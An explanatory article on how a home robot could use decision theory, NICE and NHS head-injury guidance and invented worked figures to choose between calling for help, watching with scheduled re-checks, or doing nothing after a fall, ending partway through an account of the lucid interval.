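# Watching and re-checking for delayed-onset injuries instead of calling for help at once: how a robot could defer the decision safely

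## Calling for help now, watching, or doing nothing

A delayed-onset injury is one whose dangerous signs appear minutes to days after the event that caused it. The best-known example is bleeding inside the skull after a blow to the head. Others are swelling inside a limb, the after-effects of crushing, and carbon monoxide poisoning. Hospitals commonly deal with the risk by watching the person for a set time and stepping in if anything changes. A robot in the home may face the same decision, sometimes as the only witness to the accident.

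Suppose a healthy 40-year-old, alone at home at eight in the evening, falls about half a metre from a step stool and hits their head. They never lose consciousness, they take no blood thinners, and a minute later they are on their feet and say they feel fine. A home robot that saw the fall can call for help, go back to what it was doing, or watch the person and check again at set times.

The person's good condition at one minute past eight is weak evidence of safety. It makes an injury with immediate signs less likely, but someone with a slow injury looks uninjured for a while, so the two are hard to distinguish at first look. In its current head-injury guideline, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, 2023), which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, recommends that hospitals give patients printed advice that some people seem to recover quickly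 but have complications later. Doctors call a period of normal or near-normal consciousness between a head injury and later deterioration a lucid interval.

An injured person may also say "I feel fine" to avoid burdening anyone. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a robot dog for older people, cites earlier research showing that many older owners of alarm pendants do not press the button in a real emergency for this reason. A 40-year-old may well play down a fall for the same reason. False reassurance means treating a normal check as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

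The delay has a different physical cause in each kind of injury. A small torn blood vessel can leak for hours before the pooled blood presses on the brain hard enough to change how the person talks or moves. Muscle in the forearm or lower leg lies inside a sheath that barely stretches, so when the muscle swells, the pressure rises until blood can no longer get through. Muscle trapped under a heavy weight leaks potassium and other harmful substances, which reach the heart and kidneys in large amounts once someone lifts the weight and blood flows again. Carbon monoxide, which has no smell, replaces oxygen in the blood, and some of the harm to the brain may not appear until days later.

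### The three choices and the ladder of escalation

Most head injuries are not serious, according to the NHS's public advice page, *Head injury and concussion*. A robot that called an ambulance after every knock would send crews to people who did not need them, and its owner would soon switch it off or ignore it. Doing nothing would turn out well for most people who fall as this one did, but very badly for a few. Watching is meant to find those few without sending everyone to hospital.

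Escalation means passing the decision to someone who can examine or treat the person, and the steps differ greatly in the resources they use. The lowest step is to call a neighbour or relative, who cannot diagnose a bleed but can sit with the person, wake them, notice if they are not themselves, and drive. The middle step is an advice line, NHS 111 in England, where staff ask questions and decide where the person should go. The NHS page lists vomiting or dizziness after a head injury, and any other symptom that worries the person, as reasons to contact 111. The threshold for this step is low, as NICE wants public sources of advice to encourage anyone with any concern after a head injury, however mild, to seek medical advice immediately. The highest step is to call an ambulance, on 999 in Britain.

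The person in the running case is alone, so the bottom step, bringing in a neighbour, matters more than you would expect from the neighbour's medical skill. NICE tells family doctors, ambulance crews and walk-in centres to consider sending a head-injured person to hospital when no one can observe them at home, even if they have no other risk factor. Its printed advice for patients is to have a responsible adult with them for the first 24 hours. The public NHS page gives the same figure, while Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Mild head injury* recommends 48 hours.

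All of this guidance is written for a human watcher, and a robot should not assume that it can fill that role. A robot that chooses to watch should also try to involve a person by offering to ring a relative or neighbour or, if nobody can come, the advice line. It can make either call and keep watching, because watching is an alternative only to calling an ambulance immediately or going to the emergency department.

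Being alone also affects how the person would get to hospital. The NHS tells people who have hit their head not to drive themselves there, and NICE says an ambulance should be sent if they have no other safe way to travel. If a neighbour can drive them, that reason for an ambulance no longer applies.

### Red flags after a head injury

A red flag is a sign that calls for immediate escalation, so that watching is no longer an option. NICE has separate lists for clinicians and for telephone advice services. The telephone list fits a robot better, since an adviser on the phone cannot examine the person either. It calls for an ambulance if there is:

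- unconsciousness, or anything short of full consciousness, such as trouble keeping the eyes open
- a new problem with speech, understanding, balance, walking, sight, strength or feeling
- a suspected complex skull fracture or penetrating wound (warning signs include clear fluid from the ears or nose, bleeding from an ear, bruising behind an ear, or a black eye without damage around it)
- a seizure since the injury
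- a high-energy head injury, for example from a fall of more than one metre or five stairs, or from a high-speed car crash
- no other safe way to reach the emergency department

It sends the person to an emergency department, by whatever safe transport there is, for any of these:

- loss of consciousness, even if the person has since recovered
- a gap in memory for events before or after the injury
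- a headache that persists
- any vomiting
- brain surgery at any time in the past
- a bleeding or clotting disorder
- anticoagulant or antiplatelet medicine, other than aspirin on its own
- current intoxication with alcohol or drugs
- a safeguarding concern, for example a suspicion that someone inflicted the injury
- irritability or changed behaviour
- continuing concern on the adviser's part

A high-energy injury, such as a fall from more than one metre or five stairs, needs an ambulance even if the person seems well. The public NHS page gives the same limit for calling 999. A robot that saw the fall can apply this rule without examining the person. A fall from half a metre is under the limit, but a fall from a stepladder could be over it.

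A camera cannot detect several items on these lists, such as past brain surgery, a clotting disorder, daily medication or a gap in memory. The robot can learn of them only by asking or from information it already has. If a question goes unanswered, the item remains unknown, which is a reason to choose a more urgent response.

The robot has to choose between watching and calling only when no red flag is present. If the person in the running case had vomited once, or could not remember climbing the stool, the robot should call for help at once.

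### How watching differs from doing nothing

For most of the evening, watching and doing nothing look the same, with the person reading on the sofa and the robot standing nearby. They differ in what the robot has decided in advance. An observation period is a stretch of time with a fixed end, during which the robot checks the person on a schedule and can call for help at any moment. Each scheduled check is called a re-check. An escalation trigger is a finding, chosen before the period begins, that makes the robot call for help.

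Hospitals already use observation to decide whether some children with head injuries need a scan. Under the NICE guideline, if a child has exactly one of a list of moderate risk factors, such as abnormal drowsiness, staff observe the child for at least four hours from the time of injury. They arrange a scan within the hour if the child vomits again, has another spell of abnormal drowsiness, or scores below 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of eye opening, speech and movement on which 15 is normal. If none of these happens, a clinician judges whether to continue observing. For patients admitted to a ward, the guideline also sets a schedule of checks, every half hour at first and then less often. These rules depend on trained staff and quick access to a scanner, so a home robot could follow the same pattern, but it can't be assumed to be as safe.

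Within minutes of the fall in the running case, the robot would record when each re-check is due, when the observation period ends, which findings trigger a call, and whom it will call. It also needs a default call for help that goes out automatically if the robot misses a planned re-check or cannot complete it. Without one, if the robot's battery died at ten o'clock, watching would become doing nothing without anyone knowing.

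### What home robots can do today

Existing systems mostly deal with the first minute after a fall. Meng and colleagues built a prototype on a commercial robot dog. When it detects a sudden drop of the person's body, it raises its stance, switches a light to yellow and asks "Are you okay?" It waits 60 seconds for an answer, 40 if the person's eyes also stay closed, and 20 if the person also stays down. If no answer comes in that time, it sets off the alarm. If the person says "okay", it ends the episode and clears the stored evidence of the fall.

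This system would close the 40-year-old's case before 8:05, with no later re-check. If the person then lay down to rest, the system would ask once more, and after a second "okay" it would ignore the lying posture until the rest ended. The designers wanted one check per nap, which is reasonable in a device meant for sudden incapacity, but the system might not check on someone who went from dozing to unconsciousness during that nap. The team ran 105 automated trials and 25 staged ones, with one researcher performing all the staged trials. The trials confirmed that the rules and timers work as designed, but did not measure how reliably the system recognises falls in real homes.

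Commercial devices have the same gap. Libero's *Questo sensore per la casa si accorge se cadi* (2026) describes a radar sensor, due on the European market in February 2027, that asks a fallen person aloud whether they need help and alerts relatives or carers if they are hurt or do not reply. In South Korea, care robots and smart speakers connect people who cry out to a monitoring centre. Herald Business' *'Call 119'* reports that a man in his eighties in Daejeon reached hospital this way late one night. Escalation on request depends on the person realising that something is wrong and being able to say so, and a worsening head injury can take away both abilities.

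The parts of an observation period already exist separately. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot in New Hampshire that rolls out several times a day, asks a man with dementia a yes-or-no question and reminds him to eat and drink. These are scheduled check-ins, though they are about exercise and lunch, not injuries. The *StreamingClaw Technical Report* (2026) describes software for video-watching agents that stores a time or an event to wait for and the action to take when it comes.

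Vital-sign monitoring is less certain. The maker of one American radar hub says it tracks breathing and pulse through walls, but Infor.pl's *AI aniołem stróżem seniora* (2026) could find no public peer-reviewed study of how well it works. Physical help is further off still, and it takes much more manual skill than watching someone. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported that Figure's humanoid robots completed 56% of their trials at tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes.

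Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* that general-purpose robots will need to check life signs, call an ambulance automatically, inform people nearby and stop bleeding with bandages, because a specialised rescue robot will not always be near an injured person. The survey covers people hurt by robots, but a person who fell off a stool needs the same functions. Its examples do not include repeated checking over several hours.

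### Sensitivity, onset hazard and treatable window

When there is no red flag, the choice between watching and calling depends heavily on three quantities. The figures below are invented to show what the terms mean.

Sensitivity is the share of injured people whom a check identifies. Suppose 100 people have had this fall and all have a slow bleed inside the skull. If asking "How do you feel?" at one minute past eight identifies 10 of them, the check has a sensitivity of 10% and misses the other 90. The same question at midnight might identify 70, because the bleeding has had time to cause symptoms. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the time of the check.

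Onset hazard is the chance per hour that dangerous signs begin, given that none have appeared yet. Suppose 10,000 people have had this fall and are still well at nine o'clock. If 3 of them start to show signs before ten, the onset hazard for that hour is 3 in 10,000. The next hour's hazard is calculated from the 9,997 who are still well. The hazard may rise at first, since a slow bleed takes time to cause signs, but it eventually falls because most of those who were going to deteriorate have already done so.

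The treatable window runs from the first detectable sign until treatment can no longer prevent lasting harm. Suppose a person becomes confused at 11:10 and surgery would be too late after 2:10. The wait until the next re-check, the call, the ambulance journey, the scan and the preparation for surgery must all fit within those three hours. If the robot checks every two hours and last checked at 11:00, it would find the confusion at 1:00, leaving 70 minutes for everything else.

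## How to work out whether watching is better than calling

Whether the robot should watch or call depends on the sensitivity of its checks, the onset hazard and the treatable window. It also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, such as calling an unneeded ambulance or missing a bleed. In decision theory, the harm of all these outcomes is measured on one scale. The expected harm of a choice is the sum of the harms of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. On this approach, the robot should make the choice with the lowest expected harm.

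### Value of information

A re-check does not itself slow a bleed, so it helps only because the robot can act differently depending on whether the person answers clearly. The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when a decision can depend on something learned first.

*Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020), a statistics paper about estimating the size of hard-to-reach populations, sets out the usual way to calculate the value of an observation, which goes back to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer. The decision-maker first finds the best action on present knowledge and its expected loss. They then find the best action after each result the observation could give, and average the expected losses of those actions, weighting each by the probability of its result. The value of the observation is the amount by which this average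 is lower than the first expected loss. If observing adds no loss of its own, the value cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the result. The value is zero if every possible result would lead to the same action.

Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, used this fact to design screens for the NASA Mission Control engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. In their scheme, showing a hidden reading has value only if it would change the engineer's action, and they subtract from that value the loss from the time the engineer spends reading it.

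The same test applies to a question such as "What day is it?", which is useful only if the answer could change whether the robot calls an ambulance. If the robot would call whatever the person said, asking only delays the call. Before it asks, the robot should determine which answers would make it call.

### The running case in numbers

In this example, the 40-year-old who fell off the step stool has no red flags, and p is the chance that they have a dangerous bleed. All the figures are invented and use one unit of harm that covers injury, distress and the use of emergency services.

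If the robot does nothing, a bleed does 1,000 units of harm and anything else does none, so the expected harm is 1000p, where p is the probability of a bleed. If it calls an ambulance now, the call adds 20 units of harm whether or not there is a bleed. A bleed treated this early still does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20 + 100p.

Watching starts with a loss of 1 for the checks, mostly from disturbing the person. The checks find 90% of bleeds in time. Each bleed found adds 20 for the call and 200 for the injury, which is higher than 100 because treatment starts later. The checks miss the other 10%, which add 1,000 each, so the average loss per bleed is 0.9 × 220 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 298. Among people with no bleed, 5% have a false alarm that adds 20, or 1 per person on average. If p is the probability of a bleed, the expected loss from watching is 1 + 298p + (1 − p) = 2 + 297p.

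| Chance of a bleed | Do nothing | Call now | Watch, checks find 90% | Watch, checks find 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 20.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 21 | 4.97 | 9.65 |
| 2% | 20 | 22 | 7.9 | 17.3 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 16.9 | 40.3 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 31.7 | 78.5 |

At p = 1%, watching with good checks has an expected harm of 4.97, about half that of doing nothing and less than a quarter that of calling. Without checks, the robot's best choice would be to do nothing, with an expected harm of 10. The 4.97 includes 1 for the checks themselves, so the information they provide reduces expected harm by 6.03 before that 1 is counted. A robot that knew at once who had a bleed would call only for those people, with an expected harm of 1.2. Perfect information would therefore reduce expected harm by 8.8, and no set of checks could reduce it by more than that here.

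In 1,000 such falls, ten people would have a bleed. The watching robot would call for help for nine of them and miss one. It would also call for about 50 people who are fine. The other 940 or so would have the same evening as they would without a robot.

The average benefit of watching doesn't show how often watching makes no difference. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental decisions, proposes reporting the chance that a measurement will turn out to have little value alongside its expected value. In its example, a measurement raises the expected size of a frog population by 10.4 frogs but has a 40% chance of making no difference. In the running case, watching has about a 94% chance of changing nothing. The whole benefit comes from the remaining 6%, so an owner who has seen the robot watch on several quiet evenings could reasonably, but wrongly, decide that watching is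 useless.

### Two thresholds

Doctors face the same three-way choice when they can treat a patient, leave them alone or order a test first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, showed that the choice depends on where the probability of disease falls relative to two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat if it is below the testing threshold, treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and test first if it is between the two. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

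For the robot, the lower threshold is the point where watching has the same expected loss as doing nothing. Setting 2 + 297p equal to 1000p gives p = 2/703, or about 0.28%. The upper threshold is the point where watching has the same expected loss as calling. Setting 2 + 297p equal to 20 + 100p gives p = 18/197, or about 9.1%. Watching is best between these two thresholds, and the upper one is about 32 times the lower.

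If the robot could not watch, it should call whenever p, the probability of a bleed, is above 20/(20 + 880), or about 2.2%. This is because calling saves 1000 − 120 = 880 units if the person has a bleed and wastes 20 if they don't. When the robot can watch, it should check on some people below 2.2% whom it would otherwise have left alone, and on some above 2.2% for whom it would otherwise have called an ambulance.

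The width of the range depends heavily on how good the checks are. If they find only 30% of bleeds, the expected loss from watching is 2 + 765p, and watching is best only when p is between about 0.85% and 2.7%. If they find fewer than roughly 11%, watching is not best at any value of p. Checks that find no bleeds are worse than doing nothing, because they add their own burden and some false alarms.

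False alarms narrow the range too. Suppose the checks still find 90% of bleeds but also trigger a call for half of the uninjured, perhaps because the robot mistakes ordinary evening tiredness for drowsiness. Watching then costs 11 + 288p, and it is the best option only when p is between about 1.5% and 4.8%. A designer can't make a robot safer simply by making it quicker to raise the alarm, because at some point the robot will call for nearly everyone, only later than if it had called at once.

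A red flag is a finding that puts the person above the upper threshold. If someone has vomited or cannot remember the fall, the robot doesn't need to estimate p.

More checking is pointless when p is this high. For example, if p = 20% and we treat the evening's checks as a single check with one result, the chance of a bleed after a clean result is still about 2.6%. At that level, a late call has a slightly lower expected loss (20 + 200 × 0.026) than leaving the person alone, so the robot would call whatever the check showed. Checking first would only delay the call, and the delay does harm.

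### What delay costs

Delay cost is the extra expected harm from acting later instead of now. In the example, a bleed does 100 units of harm if the robot calls at once and 200 if it calls later. Delaying a call it would make anyway therefore adds 100p units of expected harm, where p is the probability of a bleed, or 1 unit at p = 1%. By accepting such a delay, a robot that watches can avoid about 940 ambulance calls in every 1,000 falls.

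*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013; first published in 1991) offers a fuller method, since real harm does not double in a single step. It treats the value of an action as decaying while the decision-maker waits. Horvitz and Rutledge built a program called Protos that reasoned about emergency patients. It had to decide when to stop calculating and recommend a treatment, since the patient could be getting worse in the meantime.

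One way to measure the harm of a delay is to ask a person to imagine having an acute illness and getting treatment only after a certain time. The person then imagines a different treatment that either cures them instantly or kills them instantly and painlessly. The harm is measured by the risk of death at which they find the two treatments equally good. The more they would lose by waiting for the ordinary treatment, the higher the risk they will accept from the instant one. Repeating the question for a longer delay gives a higher risk, and the difference between the two answers measures the harm of the extra time. The risks are expressed in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, which a method of Howard's converts into money.

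For the person on the sofa, the onset hazard given earlier was 3 in 10,000 for one hour. If each hour between the first sign and the call adds 10 percentage points to the chance of death, and the robot checks only at the end of the hour, those who get worse will have waited half an hour on average, which adds 5 points. The added risk from delay for that hour is 0.0003 × 0.05, or 15 micromorts. Both inputs are made up, but the calculation shows why a delay that is very dangerous for one person can add little risk when averaged over everyone who looks well. Once a person has become confused, that average no longer applies, and the same half hour adds 50,000 micromorts.

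Horvitz and Rutledge used two simple curves for the decay, one in which the value falls by the same amount each second and one in which it falls by the same proportion. They also allowed several curves in sequence, which suits a slow bleed better, because the loss may be slight for some time and then steep once the pressure on the brain rises. Protos could adjust its curves to the patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A home robot might similarly use a steeper curve for an older person than for a healthy 40-year-old.

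The program repeatedly checked whether one more short spell of calculation was worth the delay. It calculated for 20 seconds in a breathing emergency, and for 40 when the researchers made the same illness less urgent. Each check was quick because it looked only one step ahead. But a robot using this method may judge that a single re-check isn't worth making even when a series of them would be.

Their analysis also implies that the probability needed to justify treatment rises as delay makes treatment less effective. In the running case, calling at once is better than doing nothing when p is above 2.2%. For a later call, the threshold rises to 2.5%, because the bleed has already done more damage and the call saves less. A robot that recalculated this threshold all evening would therefore need more and more evidence to call, partly because of its own waiting. For this reason, the escalation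 triggers should be fixed before the observation period begins, when a call would do the most good.

### Options that expire and options that persist

Some of the robot's options last longer than others. An ambulance available at eight o'clock will normally still be available at ten, but a neighbour putting on a coat to go out for the night is available for perhaps five minutes.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study decisions of this kind in *When to Commit and When to Defer*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a choice made in steps, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. They call the process "maturing" if, from one stage to the next, the decision-maker learns more while some options disappear for good. An option is "expiring" if it disappears at the end of the current stage and "persistent" if it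 remains.

They then compare three plans for using the persistent options:

- act now
- choose now, but act at the next stage whatever the new information shows
- wait for the new information, then choose and act

The information gain is how much better the third plan is than the second. The delay cost is an upper limit on what the decision-maker could lose by putting off any one of the persistent options. If the information gain is at least as large as the delay cost, then at least one of the expiring options, which include ending the stage and waiting, is a best decision at the present stage. In that case, the robot can decide about the neighbour now and leave the decision about the ambulance until the next re-check.

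The running case passes this test at p = 1%. The persistent options are to call an ambulance and not to call one. If the robot had to choose now and act after the checks, its best plan would be not to call, with a loss of 11 including the checks. Choosing after the checks reduces the loss to 4.97, so the information gain is 6.03. Putting off a fixed choice adds at most 2 to the loss, because calling an ambulance has a loss of 21 now and 23 later. Deferring is justified because 6.03 is more than 2. At p = 10%, the test fails because the gain is 9.3 and delay could add up to 11. Calling now is the better choice there, with a loss of 30 against 31.7 for deferring.

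Passing the test is enough to justify waiting, but waiting can still be right when the test fails. At p = 0.3%, the information gain is about 1.1, less than the 1.3 lost by delaying, yet watching has an expected loss of 2.89, compared with 3 for doing nothing. When the test fails, Liu and colleagues compare each persistent option directly with the best expiring one.

The theorem requires the robot to decide about an expiring option first, but not to take it. Suppose asking the neighbour to stay counts as 2 units of harm. If the robot's own checks find only 30% of bleeds and the neighbour's company would raise this to 90%, asking reduces the expected harm at p = 1% from 9.65 to 6.97, including those 2 units, so the robot should ask. If the robot already finds 90% and the neighbour would raise this to 95%, the neighbour's company prevents only about 0.4 units of expected harm, which is less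 than 2, so the neighbour can go out. The choice therefore depends on how well the robot can detect a bleed by itself. A designer who doesn't know that should lean towards asking, because by ten o'clock it will be too late to ask.

A more serious difficulty is that calling an ambulance may not count as a persistent option. The theorem requires that persistent options are certain to remain available at the next stage. Calling doesn't meet that condition if the robot's battery may run out, the internet connection may drop, or heavy snow is about to close the road, so in those cases it is partly an expiring option. A default call brings the real situation closer to the one the theorem assumes.

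Liu and colleagues tested the idea on ordering stock, moving cash between accounts and finding treasure in mazes. In the stock task, a cheaper supplier stopped taking orders before a better forecast of demand arrived, while a more expensive one stayed open. Software that waited for the forecast before using the more expensive supplier did better than software that could order from either at any time. When late orders carried a surcharge, always waiting was the best policy only until the surcharge reached about 0.54 per item. Above that, ordering early was better in some situations. These results don't show how much waiting would help with head injuries, but the surcharge experiment has a medical parallel. Always waiting for the next re-check may be right for an injury that worsens slowly and wrong for one that worsens fast.

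### Whether waiting always helps

Economists have a general argument for keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when its value as wilderness is uncertain. Development cannot be undone, but land left alone can still be developed later, when more is known. Waiting therefore has an extra value, called option value, that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. In 2007 Driffield and Smith applied similar reasoning to watchful waiting, the practice of monitoring a patient and holding treatment in reserve.

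For a robot, irreversibility can be a reason to wait or to call. An ambulance journey cannot be undone, and waiting might have shown that nobody needed it. The damage from an untreated bleed cannot be undone either, and it is far worse. Watching keeps both choices open only while the injury is still treatable. The figure of 2 + 297p already includes this option value, because it assumes that the robot will decide after seeing the results of its checks. Adding a further bonus for flexibility would count the same benefit twice.

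Shaiderman and Solan (2026) proved in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* that a later decision can be worse than an earlier one, even when the decision-maker has made more observations. In their model, a hidden state changes from day to day according to fixed probabilities. Each day the decision-maker guesses the state and learns whether the guess was right. Only the guess on the final day counts.

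Their simplest example has two states. When the system is in state 1, it stays there with probability 2/3, and when it is in state 2, it moves to state 1 with probability 1/2. It starts in state 1 with probability 2/3, so someone who guesses its current state on the first day, with no observations, will say "state 1" and be right 66.7% of the time. Someone who guesses on the second day knows where the system was on the first, but it may have moved since, and the best guess is right only 61.1% of the time. On the third day the figure is 60.2%, and it keeps falling towards 60%. Each extra day brings one more observation but also gives the system one more chance to move, and in this example the second effect is larger.

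Shaiderman and Solan also proved that more observations never make the final decision worse if the system starts in its long-run balance, where the chance of each state is the same every day. However, more observations may stop making the decision better. In one four-state example, observations after the first two add nothing.

A fresh head injury is not in balance, since the person's condition may be changing in one direction, so extra observations come with no guarantee. The robot is better placed than the model's decision-maker, who must wait for a fixed day, because it can call at any moment. The model still offers a narrower lesson for a robot that plans to make its one real decision at midnight. Clear answers at nine, ten and eleven describe the person only at those times, so the robot cannot assume that a longer record will make up for the later hour.

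### Expected harm or precaution

Everything so far has used an expected-harm rule, under which the robot adds up the expected harms of each option and picks the one with the smallest total. A precautionary rule instead limits the chance of the worst outcome, and the robot may not exceed that limit however much doing so would reduce other harms.

Suppose the precautionary rule limits the chance of a missed bleed to 0.05%. Watching misses 10% of bleeds, so at p = 1% it leaves a 0.1% chance of a missed bleed, twice the limit. The robot must call now, even though calling has about four times the expected harm of watching. With these figures, the precautionary rule allows watching only up to p = 0.5%, while the expected-harm rule allows it up to 9.1%. The precautionary rule also requires the robot to start watching at p = 0.05%, while the expected-harm rule would have it do nothing until 0.28%.

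The best case for precaution is that nobody knows p for the person on the sofa, and the sensitivity of the robot's checks may be only a guess. An error in p does fairly little damage. If the robot uses a p of 1% when the true value is 15%, watching has an expected loss of 46.6, compared with 35 for calling. An error in sensitivity can do more damage. At p = 5%, a designer who believes the checks find 90% of bleeds will choose to watch, at an expected loss of 16.9. If the checks really find 30%, the expected loss is 40.3, compared with 25 for calling. A doctor with poor judgement harms only their own patients, but every robot with the same software would give the same false reassurance, and a popular model could miss bleeds in thousands of homes before anyone saw the pattern.

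Another reason for a limit is that the person who would suffer from a missed bleed did not consent to the figures in the calculation. A manufacturer that saves money by avoiding unneeded calls also benefits from a low estimate of the danger. A fixed limit is easier for a regulator to check than a long list of assumed values.

The argument for the expected-harm rule is that it includes harm to everyone the decision affects, while a limit leaves out the harm caused by staying below it. At p = 0.5%, watching has an expected harm of about 3.5 and calling has one of 20.5. A robot following the precautionary rule would watch someone just below that point and call for someone just above it. Their risks are almost the same, but calling does about six times as much expected harm.

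Someone who greatly fears the worst outcome can also use an expected-harm rule, by assigning that outcome more harm. For calling to be the better choice at p = 1%, a missed bleed would have to count as about 17,000 units of harm, not 1,000. If each call counts as 20 units, anyone following the precautionary rule is in effect treating one missed bleed as worse than 850 ambulance journeys. Some people would accept that ratio, and writing it down lets them see what they are accepting.

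The two rules also need different calculations. *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* points out that the standard value of information applies only to someone who minimises expected loss, not to someone with a risk-averse rule. A designer who adopts a limit therefore cannot use the figure of 6.03 to judge whether the checks are worthwhile. The relevant figure for that designer is the chance of a missed bleed, which is still too high even though the checks cut it from 1% to 0.1%.

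Clinical practice combines the two approaches, and a robot could do the same. The red-flag lists are precautionary, since one episode of vomiting sends a person to hospital whatever the calculated harm. For people with no red flag, the expected-harm rule seems the better guide, provided the sensitivity figure is cautious. At p = 1%, the choice hardly depends on how sensitive the checks are assumed to be, because even checks that find only 30% of bleeds leave watching slightly better than doing nothing and much better than calling. At p = 5%, the choice depends almost entirely on that assumption, so a robot with untested checks should call.

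### What unneeded calls cost

Supporters of the expected-harm rule also reply that calling for help as a precaution can itself harm people. An ambulance crew with a healthy 40-year-old cannot go to a heart attack. A stranger arriving at nine at night may frighten or embarrass the person. After a few such calls, an owner may switch the robot off, and then nobody will be watching when the next fall happens.

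In the example, over 1,000 falls at p = 1%, a robot that always calls sends 1,000 ambulances, while a robot that watches sends about 59. The extra 941 journeys prevent one missed bleed and bring earlier treatment to nine other people. Whether this is a good use of ambulances depends on what the crews would otherwise be doing. An extra journey may harm nobody on a quiet night, but when emergency patients are already waiting, a few of the 941 could delay help for someone who is dying.

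The loss assigned to a call is therefore the figure most open to dispute, and changing it moves the upper threshold a great deal. If a call counts as a loss of 5 units instead of 20, watching is best when the chance of a bleed is between about 0.17% and 2.0%. If it counts as 100, the range is about 0.94% to 35%. A person with a 5% chance of a bleed should then get an ambulance if the loss is 5 units, but checks if it is 100. At a 1% chance, watching is best with either value.

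Evidence on whether unwanted calls distress people is indirect. The pendant research that Meng and colleagues cite suggests that they do, since some people would rather go without help than trouble anyone. But pendant owners decide for themselves whether to call, so we can't infer from this research how people react when a machine calls for them. Some may be relieved that they did not have to ask.

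Too many alerts also wear down the people who receive them. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, when frequent false alarms make them slower to respond to real ones. Horvitz and Barry review experiments in which people worked more slowly as the amount of information displayed grew, and faster when the experimenters filtered out irrelevant information. A neighbour who gets a message after every bump may stop reading the messages, so even the lowest level of escalation has a drawback.

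We can use the example to test the argument about switching off. Suppose 1,000 owners each have two falls, some months apart, with a 1% chance of a bleed each time, and a bleed goes unnoticed if the robot is off. The robot that always calls misses no bleeds at the first fall, but it sends 990 people an ambulance they don't need. If a share f of them then switch it off, it misses about 9.9f bleeds at the second fall. The robot that watches misses one bleed at each fall, and a few of its owners also switch it off after false alarms. The two robots miss the same number of bleeds when f is about 21%. Above that, the robot that always calls misses more, even if we ignore the unneeded ambulances.

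That figure is a break-even point, not a prediction. The pendant research gives no estimate of f, but a manufacturer could measure it by recording how many owners turn the feature off after a false call. The reply does not apply where the owner cannot switch the robot off, as in a care home that sets the policy for all its residents, and it is weak for a person who will probably have only one such fall. For a private home over several years, it is a serious objection to calling every time.

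A robot can still be cautious without calling an ambulance, however. At p = 1%, watching alone exceeds the limit of a 0.05% chance of a missed bleed. If a neighbour sits with the person and this raises the share of bleeds found from 90% to 95%, the chance of a miss falls to exactly 0.05%, which meets the limit. The expected harm is then about 6.6, including 2 units for the neighbour's trouble, compared with 21 for calling at once. Asking the neighbour was not quite worthwhile under the expected-harm rule, but under the precautionary rule it is the way to stay within the limit with by far the least expected harm, so the robot should ring the neighbour before they go out.

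## Head injury and the lucid interval

The worked example used an invented 1% chance of a dangerous bleed. Studies of real patients show roughly how common such bleeds are and how long one can stay hidden. The closest test so far of the robot's choice is a large trial in which hospitals either watched people with a head injury or scanned them straight away.

### Concussion and bleeding inside the skull

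Concussion is a temporary disturbance in how the brain works. Da Dalt, Parri and colleagues (2018), in *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury*, use a definition that a conference on concussion in sport agreed in 2012. The symptoms usually start quickly and clear up by themselves, though in some people they develop over minutes to hours. A person can have a concussion without losing consciousness, and a standard scan shows nothing wrong. Concussion is seldom fatal. Most children recover fully within two weeks, but some still have symptoms after a month, according to Alsuwais, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *An update on paediatric traumatic brain injury in the emergency department*.

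A CT scan, which uses X-rays to image the head in slices, can show bleeding inside the skull. An epidural haematoma, also called an extradural haematoma, is a pool of blood between the skull and the dura, the tough membrane that lines it. A subdural haematoma lies beneath the dura, often comes from a torn vein, and can grow much more slowly. Observation is meant to catch these bleeds before they do lasting harm.

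Headache, vomiting, dizziness and drowsiness can come from either a concussion or a bleed inside the skull. If the 40-year-old who fell off the step stool has a bad headache at ten o'clock, concussion is the more likely cause, but neither the robot nor a neighbour can rule out a bleed. The robot therefore has to call for help, even though most of the calls it makes for this reason will turn out to be for concussion.

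SBU, the Swedish agency that assesses health technology, pooled 31 studies covering 25,222 patients with what it calls minor head injury. All had briefly lost consciousness or memory but had a normal physical examination at the hospital. About 9% had an abnormal scan, 1% needed surgery or other major treatment, and 0.1% died.

The person in the running case has a milder injury than these patients, because they never lost consciousness and they remember the fall. Scandinavian guidelines class this as a minimal head injury and do not require a scan, because the risk of bleeding is close to zero, according to HTA syd's *Biomarkörer som stöd inför beslut om datortomografi vid lätt huvudskada hos vuxna* (2026), a report from southern Sweden's health technology assessment unit. The chance of a bleed is therefore realistically well below 1%. It may even be below 0.28%, the level above which watching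 is better than doing nothing in the worked example. The reasons to watch this person are that watching is little trouble and that the robot may have wrong or missing information, such as a medicine the person forgot to mention.

### How a lucid interval arises

An epidural haematoma usually develops in this order:

1. The blow tears a blood vessel, most often the middle meningeal artery, which runs along the inside of the skull near the temple. The same blow may cause a concussion that knocks the person out for a moment.
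2. The concussion wears off and the person wakes up. Some people never lose consciousness at all.
3. Blood leaks out at high pressure, peels the dura away from the bone and collects in the gap. At first some of the fluid around the brain and some of the blood in its veins move out of the way, so the pressure inside the skull hardly rises. The person feels well or has only a headache.
4. The spare room runs out. Each further millilitre of blood now raises the pressure steeply, and the person becomes drowsy or confused.
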